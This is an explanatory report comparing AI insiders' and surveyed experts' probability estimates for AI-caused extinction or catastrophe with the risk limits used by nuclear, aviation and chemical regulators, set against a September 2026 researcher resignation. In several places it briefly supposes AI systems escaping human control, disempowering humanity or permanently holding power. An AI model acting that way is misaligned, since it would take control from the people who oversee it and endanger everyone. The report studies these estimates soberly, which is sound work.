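# AI insiders' estimates of catastrophe compared with the risk limits of nuclear, aviation and chemical regulators

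## Two kinds of number: stated odds of AI catastrophe and limits on industrial risk

Some AI insiders (people who lead AI companies, work at them or recently left them) have estimated the chance that AI will kill everyone or cause a comparable disaster, often at 10% or more. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical sites use limits for rare disasters that range from one in ten thousand down to one in a billion. Critics of the AI companies compare the two and conclude that the companies are taking a gamble that no government would permit in another industry. Others reply that the percentages are personal guesses and that nobody should treat them as engineering calculations.

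The comparison reached a mass audience in the second week of September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned in a thread of seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were heading "straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives express that fear in private but choose milder words for the press. He also compared AI directly with other industries, in a line that Axios reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could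 kill all humans*: "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that work to find one was not clearly on track. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on overseeing AI systems, then wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks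 said the companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Hubinger's widely repeated 10% figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet. He stressed that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same.

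A few days later Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The analogy rightly refers to the next generation of aircraft, since Hubinger was also talking about future systems. But "ending in catastrophe" is ambiguous. It could mean a one-in-ten chance of a single crash somewhere in thirty years of flying, a risk the real industry far exceeds. Or it could mean, as most readers will have understood it, that the passenger has a one-in-ten chance of dying on the flight.

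### How companies and critics reacted

An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, had always been open about "unprecedented risks" as well as benefits, and favoured a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its releases. On 12 September, PBS News quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as believing that even an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if researchers spent it on alignment (*Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). The next day, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blogger paddo (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

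Others thought the danger itself was overblown, and The Next Web collected several of their responses in *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". The AI researcher Gary Marcus considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans.

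Anthropic was weeks away from a planned public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. Those who suspected marketing reasoned roughly that a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and that investors pay for powerful products. Some critics added that a frightened government might write rules that favour the companies already in the lead.

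Coxon had anticipated this ("This is not a marketing stunt") and had some evidence for his denial. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI. His defence doesn't cover Hubinger and Marks, who stayed at the company. But "we have no plan" is a strange thing to tell prospective shareholders, and the post carried an obvious commercial risk. David Sacks, who chairs the US President's council of science advisers, responded by demanding that the share sale wait until someone had investigated the claims.

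In its prospectus, which became public on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a filing of this kind. These warnings probably deserve some weight. Lawyers write risk sections partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, which gives them a reason to make the warnings sweeping. But a company answers to securities law for its prospectus in a way that it doesn't for an employee's post on X, and this prospectus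 repeats the substance of what the employees had said. The warnings that Nolan and Mills quote include no probabilities, and the percentages remain the statements of individuals.

Neither the sincerity of a warning nor the size of its audience makes an estimate accurate. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Coxon was acting in good faith and that a substantial group at the leading companies shares his views. But Lambert put the chance of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing", and suspected that people who spend their days inside those companies lose touch in ways that distort their forecasts. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for a very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that true and false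 warnings can spread by the same mechanism, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep seeing it.

### What the numbers measure

Comparing Hubinger's 10% with a reactor's risk limit requires a few simple concepts from the study of risk that are easy to lose track of in an argument.

One is the period each number covers. The *annual risk* of an event is the probability that it happens within one year. If a house on a flood plain has an annual flood risk of 1%, and each year's chance is independent of the others, the chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Hubinger's 10% covers a decade. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, which in September 2026 was at most a little over four years away. Industrial regulators mostly count by the year or by the hour of operation. Risk can also be spread unevenly over a period. If Hubinger thinks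 that current models pose little danger, most of his 10% must fall in the later part of the ten years.

Risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. Suppose one machine has a one in ten chance of killing a single worker, and another has a one in ten thousand chance of killing a thousand people. Multiplying likelihood by deaths gives 0.1 expected deaths for each, but few people would regard the two machines as equally acceptable, and regulators often demand more of the second. A percentage therefore describes a risk only partly unless the harm is also stated. Hubinger's estimate clearly referred to "all humans", while Marks's included outcomes that were "similarly bad". Amodei's best-known figure, 25%, was for things going "really, really badly", which doesn't specify the harm precisely. Lambert complained that people say "existential risk" and mean very different things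 by it.

Risk figures also differ in whose risk they measure. *Individual risk* is the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular exposed person. *Societal risk* is the yearly chance that it kills at least a given number of people in a single event. Suppose a chemical plant next to a village of 1,000 people has a small leak about once in 100 years, and each leak kills one villager at random. Each villager's individual risk is then one in 100 times one in 1,000, or one in 100,000 a year. If the plant instead never leaks but explodes once in 100,000 years, on average, and kills the entire village, each villager's individual risk is the same. The societal risk is different, because the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people is zero in the first case and one in 100,000 a year in the second.

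Extinction is the extreme case of an accident like a plant explosion, because it would kill everyone. Each living person's chance of dying in it therefore equals the chance that it happens.

An estimate is how large someone thinks a risk is, while a limit is how much risk someone will accept. If an engineer estimates that a bridge has a one in a million chance of collapsing this year, and the road authority's limit is one in 100,000, the bridge stays open. If inspectors then find cracks and the engineer raises the estimate to one in a thousand, the authority closes the bridge, though its limit hasn't changed. An estimate depends on evidence and can be wrong, whereas a limit is a decision that depends on what people value, what the activity is good for and who bears the danger. For AI, this report uses *catastrophe estimate* to mean a person's stated probability of extinction, or of a disaster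 of a named size. It uses *risk limit* to mean the level above which a regulator or a company will not accept an activity, or will accept it only with further measures.

Hubinger estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe, but he did not say that he or Anthropic considered that risk acceptable. The Next Web, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that the number was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events are not measurements.

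### The comparison, and three claims people draw from it

The odds of about one in ten for AI catastrophe are between a thousand and a hundred million times larger than the industrial limits, which range from one in ten thousand to one in a billion. But these figures have different units, so the size of the gap depends on how one reconciles them. Hubinger's one in ten is the chance of one worldwide event over ten years. The nuclear limit of one in ten thousand is the yearly chance of severe fuel damage at one reactor, which may well kill nobody. The aircraft certification limit of one in a billion is the chance, per hour of flight, of a failure that would destroy the aircraft. Limits for chemical sites often concern the yearly risk to one person living nearby. Choosing a decade instead of an hour as the period can change the ratio by a factor of nearly 90,000, and choosing a whole fleet instead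 of one aircraft changes it again.

People who cite the gap often conflate three claims: that the numbers differ, that the difference shows wrongdoing, and that it shows development should stop. A person can hold one without the others, and the September exchange has examples of nearly every combination.

Arithmetic can show that the stated odds and the industrial risk limits differ, once the units match and it is clear what each speaker meant. Concluding that anyone is doing wrong also requires a moral premise, such as that nobody may impose a risk of this size on people who haven't agreed to it, whatever their competitors are doing. Hubinger gave the number and defended his employer's efforts in the same post. Coxon, who held much the same view of the danger, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

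In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport condemns the companies despite not believing that their systems can become superintelligent. Part of Newport's complaint is that the companies keep developing something they themselves say could kill everyone. That charge holds even if the insiders' estimates are badly wrong, as long as they believe them. If they are exaggerating for effect, the charge fails and a different one applies.

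Whether development should stop depends on what stopping would do. The risk might even rise if one company halted and a more careless one took the lead. Coxon attributed this reasoning to Anthropic and rejected it. "Stop" also covers several proposals. Coxon said that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Amodei wanted a slower pace and wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Newport would end work only on software agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, asked for an international treaty and did not base his case on anyone's percentage. He wrote that the debate ranged from fears of the end of humanity to talk of marketing hype, and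 that "either way, governments must now step in".

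## What the insiders' percentages refer to

Hubinger specified an event, the death of all humans, and a period, the next decade. Few other well-known estimates include both. People in the field usually talk about their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. Some mean literal extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

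Most of the numbers come from interviews and public events and are then repeated in collections of quotations. Two of the fullest collections come from people who want to prevent superintelligence. One is by ControlAI, a campaign group, which dates each quotation. The other, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Both groups had a reason to pick alarming statements, so their collections are better evidence of how insiders phrase their estimates than of how common high estimates are. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* also reports Amodei's 25%, which he gave on stage at an Axios event when asked about his p(doom).

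| Who | Estimate and event | Period | Condition | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Not stated | None stated | October 2023; ControlAI |
| Dario Amodei | 25% that "things go really, really badly" (event undefined) | Not stated | None stated | September 2025, Axios AI + DC Summit; TechRadar |
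| Elon Musk, xAI | 20% chance of "annihilation" | Not stated | None stated | February 2025; ControlAI |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% that killer robots annihilate humanity | 5 to 10 years | None stated | March 2025, answering Senator Ted Cruz; ControlAI |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% that AI kills all humans | Next decade | None stated, but he meant future systems | September 2026, his own post on X |
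| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | More than 50% for "the existential threat" | Not stated | None stated | June 2024; ControlAI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% for "p(doom)" (event undefined) | Not stated | None stated | More recent than the 50%; Axios |
| Jan Leike, Anthropic, formerly OpenAI | Between 10% and 90% for "p(doom)" (event undefined) | Not stated | None stated | 2023; If Anyone Builds It |
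| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | 70% for "AI doom" (event undefined) | Not stated | None stated | 2023; If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI | 20% that most humans die | Within 10 years of the condition | If someone builds AI that makes human labour obsolete | 2023; If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano | 46% that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" | Within 10 years of the condition | The same | 2023; If Anyone Builds It |
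| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | About 20% that she herself dies from AI | Before 2100 | None stated | 2023; If Anyone Builds It |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for human extinction | Within a year of the condition | If someone builds roughly human-level AI | June 2011; ControlAI |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | No percentage: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Not stated | None stated | Quoted September 2026; Axios |
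| Sundar Pichai, Google | No percentage: "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | Not stated | None stated | June 2025; ControlAI |

Only Hubinger, Krakovna and Musk, in his reply to Senator Cruz, gave estimates for a definite event over a span of calendar years. Cruz chose the event by asking about "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk supplied the odds and the dates.

LeCun's position is harder to trace than lists of p(doom) figures suggest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives him "a confident 0%" but elsewhere attaches his name to an illustrative scenario, "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", in which the risk is below 0.01%. Axios quotes only his comparison with nuclear war and his remark that any guess is a wild one. He clearly thinks the risk is very small, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

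Hinton's two figures may measure different things rather than reflect a change of mind. When he gave the higher number in 2024, he added that he doesn't usually say it, because other people think the risk is lower. So more than 50% may be his own assessment of the arguments, and 10–20% what he believes after giving some weight to colleagues who disagree. Both are reasonable to report, but a list of p(doom) figures doesn't distinguish between them.

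### Why equal percentages can disagree

Twenty per cent is a common estimate, but it refers to different outcomes. Musk gave it for annihilation, Christiano for the death of most humans soon after very powerful AI arrives, and Krakovna for her own death. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher and one of the founders of modern AI, also put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at about 20% in 2023.

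Krakovna's answer is an individual risk measured over a lifetime. A disaster that killed one person in five would give each person a 20% chance of dying in it, without wiping out humanity. Musk's percentage refers to an event that leaves no survivors, and Christiano's refers to one that could leave a billion or more.

Christiano's estimate depends heavily on which event is meant. He put the chance that most humans die at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future at 46%. The second figure can include worlds in which nearly everyone lives but AI systems or a small group of people permanently hold all the power. He could have honestly given either number if an interviewer had asked only for his p(doom).

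Two researchers can also give the same percentage but disagree about the risk of extinction. Suppose one thinks there is a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI, and that one in ten such cases ends in extinction. The other thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction. Both say "10%", but the second researcher's estimate of extinction is ten times the first's.

Writers who quote these percentages often narrow what they refer to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei's 10–25% as evidence that company leaders share a concern specifically about misaligned AI. But Amodei was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization," which would also include a pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI's help, or a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent.

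The estimates also depend on how the question divides up possible futures. Amodei paired his 25% with a 75% chance "that things go really, really well", which left no room for a mediocre result. Musk likewise paired a 20% chance of annihilation with an 80% chance of a good outcome. Someone who expects both large gains and serious harms has to count that outcome as either good or bad, so the bad 25% may include some mixed outcomes.

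Finally, the percentages can be confusing because some depend on conditions. Legg and Christiano both assumed that very capable AI exists, so getting an overall probability requires multiplying their figures by the chance that it gets built. Less obviously, estimates can also depend on what the rest of society does. Pichai called the underlying risk high but was optimistic, because he expects humanity to unite against the danger if it becomes plain. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that extinction would be more likely than not if he saw little international coordination. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) figures because a person may give a high number believing either that nothing can prevent a catastrophe or that people could prevent it but won't.

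### The AI Impacts surveys

In a survey, at least, everyone answers the same questions. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and has kept most of its questions unchanged since. In the summer of 2022, it tried to contact about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

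The famous 5% figure rests on a large assumption, that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to suppose this and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 5% is the median for the worst outcome. About 48% of respondents gave that outcome at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

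That 48% is a share of the 559 people who answered the question. Far fewer answered the question about extinction. AI Impacts wrote two versions of it and gave each to a random subset of respondents. One version, answered by 149 people, asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other, answered by 162, asked for the probability that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI.

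*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition, which widened the pool to six conferences and journals. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered a $50 reward and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. They also added a third extinction question, limited to the next 100 years.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
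|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| The same | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| The same | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from failure to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| The same | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
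| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In the table, extinction through loss of control has a higher median than extinction from any AI cause. It can't be more probable, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be noise, since different people answered each version, or that a more specific story feels more likely. Much larger groups gave the same medians in 2023, which makes noise a weaker explanation.

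In 2023, survey respondents gave a mean of 16% for extinction or disempowerment but 9% for *all* extremely bad outcomes, even though they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists before giving the second figure. The question format probably explains much of the difference, because people who must divide 100% among five outcomes leave less for the worst one than people who consider it alone. This matters for Amodei's 25%, since a conference interviewer who asks only about disaster may well get a higher number than a survey would get from the same person.

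Scientists argued about the 2023 survey as soon as it appeared, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took a doomer's perspective, and he objected to the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such emails, so that the answers come from junior researchers and people keen to be heard. Others distrusted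 the funding of AI Impacts, some of which has come from organisations close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions (Grace, in *FAQ*). Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject a little or very little gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. As for Mitchell's worry about junior researchers, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the "extremely bad" estimates, in the version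 of their paper published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

These answers deal with the sample fairly well. It would take an implausible amount of bias to produce a 5% median among people who have hardly considered the matter. Dietterich is right that the "extremely bad" question has a built-in assumption, but the extinction questions don't, and their medians are no lower. Van Erven's point is the hardest to answer, and Grace grants a good part of it. She accepts that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction rather than disempowerment or other disasters, and some write-in comments suggest that the share for literal extinction is low. Reporting the survey as "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

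People who are more familiar with the arguments about AI risk seem to be more concerned. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that the least familiar were the least worried. Grace found a weaker pattern, in which people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This could mean that the arguments are persuasive, or equally that worried people seek them out.

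AI Impacts ran a fourth edition in 2024, and when Grace wrote her reply its results were still "coming soon".

### Experts against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered and natural diseases and other sources, and tried to persuade one another. Some were specialists in those fields, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about events a few months or years away.

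The figures for AI are estimates of the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk said 2%, and those who study existential risk in general said 4.75%. Grace and colleagues compare these results with their own and give 95% confidence intervals for the medians of 0.49% to 10% for AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters. The intervals overlap, so the eightfold gap between the medians is rather uncertain.

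*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median estimates of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters for extinction from all causes combined. The same groups' medians for a global catastrophe short of extinction were 20% and 9%. The superforecasters thus thought a catastrophe nine times as likely as extinction, so an estimate can depend heavily on which of the two outcomes it refers to.

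Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This removes a simple reason for preferring the lower number, that superforecasters are more accurate, but gives no reason to prefer the higher one. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead take a different view of long-run extinction when more questions resolve in 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

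The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers AI's overall impact on society and the arrival of human-level AI, but not extinction. It therefore doesn't update the 3% and 0.38% medians, which date from before the release of ChatGPT. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their figure when they assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070, so their low estimate in 2022 may have largely reflected an expectation of slow progress.

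### The 2026 Delphi study

The largest recent survey asked about a nearer and much milder kind of disaster. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They worked in industry, academia, government and elsewhere, so this survey too mostly covers people outside the leading AI companies. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their ratings.

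Each expert assessed some of 24 risks, from fraud to weapons development, by dividing 100% among five levels of harm that the risk might cause by late 2030. Harm counted as "catastrophic", the top level, if it met any one of three criteria, which were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

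When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective" countermeasures, both of those fell to 12%. Misalignment, the risk closest to Hubinger's concern, fell from about 17% to 9%. Five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment, stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

A loss of $100 billion is grave but far short of extinction. The Japanese government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident cost more than that. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, perhaps financial loss because it is easy to count, and that the thresholds may not be equally serious. A 12% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm and a 12% chance from weapons may therefore refer to outcomes of very different severity.

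Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability of catastrophe, and they warn against reading the results as a high one. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the disasters are probably correlated. A world in which AI-assisted weapons kill a million people is likely to be one where other things have gone wrong as well.

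Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that mature fields like nuclear power and aviation would regard risks this large as "intolerable". He is surely right if the risk is of a million deaths, since no regulator would license a reactor with a one-in-ten chance of killing that many people within five years. But the survey doesn't show how much of each percentage refers to deaths rather than financial losses or damage to institutions, so it's unclear how far his comparison holds.

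### What insiders have in common, and who gives no number

Insiders don't agree on a figure near 10%. Differences in wording can't explain the gap between Kokotajlo's 70% and LeCun's near-zero estimate, and Leike gives a range of 10–90%. Hinton, Amodei and Musk have each given more than one estimate. Some people outside the companies give higher estimates than any of these insiders. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says 99.99%.

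Two people who talk to insiders have made broad claims about their views. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said in May 2023 that he had met nobody in the AI labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the following year that the companies think there is "maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control and facing extinction. Both statements are hearsay, and LeCun, who worked at Meta in 2023, is an obvious exception to Tallinn's. Grace reports that in the AI Impacts data, researchers in industry, taken separately, also gave a median of at least 5% for outcomes of this kind. This evidence is firmer but supports a weaker claim, and most of these researchers presumably don't work at the handful of companies trying to build superintelligence.

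Several of the most powerful insiders have avoided giving percentages. ControlAI's long list of quotations includes no percentage from Pichai, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Coxon and Marks gave none in September 2026 either, though their warnings set off the exchange. Yet Altman and Hassabis both signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When an interviewer asked Altman in October 2025 whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's existence, he said yes.

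## How nuclear, aviation and chemical regulators limit risk

AI insiders choose which event and period to estimate, and often leave one of them vague. Safety regulators must specify the event, the period and the people at risk, because an engineer needs all three to show that a plant is safe enough. Industrial risk limits therefore have precise units, but these differ between industries, as do the consequences for an operator who exceeds a limit.

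| What the figure covers | Figure | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors: core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor-year | Benchmark |
| US reactors: large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 | Per reactor-year | Benchmark |
| US reactors: prompt death of an average neighbour in an accident | 0.1% of other accident risks, or about 1 in 2 million | Per plant-year | Policy goal |
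| British nuclear sites: death of one person in an accident | 1 in 10,000 (unacceptable above this); 1 in a million (little scrutiny below this) | Per year | Guidance for inspectors |
| British nuclear sites: 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000; 1 in 10 million | Per site per year | Guidance for inspectors |
| Airliners: one catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion | Per flight hour | Guidance on meeting a binding rule |
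| Dutch chemical sites: death of one person at a given spot | 1 in a million | Per year | Binding for homes and similar buildings |
| Dutch chemical sites: N or more deaths | 0.001/N² | Per site per year | Former national guide value |
| British industrial sites: 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | Per year | Published criterion, not law |

Of these figures, only the Dutch limit on individual risk is binding. Regulators use the rest as goals, benchmarks or guidance, alongside binding rules that are mostly qualitative.

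### The US safety goals for reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires US regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public from reactors, but Congress left them to decide what that meant. For two decades nobody had a method for calculating the probability of a serious accident, so engineers made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and relied on several layers of protection (defence in depth).

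That changed in 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its Reactor Safety Study, a *probabilistic risk assessment*. This method calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the component failures and errors that lead to it. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of losing all power is 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 200,000. If a shared cause such as a flood also stops both generators in one outage in 1,000, the yearly chance rises to about one in 18,000, so an analyst who overlooked the flood would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11.

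In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, urged it to consider stating in numbers how safe a reactor should be. In 1976, the committee had offered Congress an interim figure of one in a million per reactor-year for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. The NRC tried out a first set of goals from 1983 and issued its final policy in 1986. The policy was unchanged in August 2025, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

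The 1986 policy has two goals in words. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity. The NRC uses two numerical objectives to judge whether plants achieve this:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
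- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed for new types of reactor translates the NRC's safety goals into limits of one in 2 million per plant-year for prompt death and one in 500,000 for death from cancer. These figures imply an assumed yearly chance, for an average American, of about one in 2,000 of dying in an accident and one in 500 of dying of cancer.

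The NRC chose 0.1% because it expected that, at that level, people living or working nearby would have no special concern about the plant. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

Both objectives concern individual risk, as the advisory committee pointed out about the cancer objective in 1985. That objective doesn't depend on how many people live nearby, so a reactor beside a city has to meet the same percentage as one beside a few farms, although an accident at the city reactor could kill far more people. The US policy has a qualitative goal for societal risk but sets no maximum frequency for accidents that kill a hundred or a thousand people.

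The goals also contain no figure for contaminated land, and the NRC decided against adding one in 2001 and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident. When it drafted the goals in 1983, the NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Its figures are therefore not fully comparable with estimates like Amodei's 10–25%, which can include attacks by people who use AI as a weapon.

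### Where one in 10,000 comes from

The best-known nuclear figure is for *core damage frequency*, the estimated yearly chance that one reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged, whether or not radioactivity escapes. The NRC's trial goals of 1983 included a limit of one in 10,000 a year for a large-scale core melt, but the commissioners dropped it from the final 1986 policy. In 1990 they brought it back as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention.

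The figure of one in 10,000 partly reflects what engineers could credibly show, as well as how often the public would put up with a ruined reactor. The advisory committee that proposed it in 1980 doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures that are hard to foresee. The committee therefore wanted a separate limit on the chance that melted fuel leads to a large release, so that safety wouldn't depend on preventing core damage alone.

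The NRC had more trouble setting a guideline for releases of radioactivity. In 1986 it proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". Its staff spent several years looking for a definition. They found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and in 1993 the commissioners let them stop looking.

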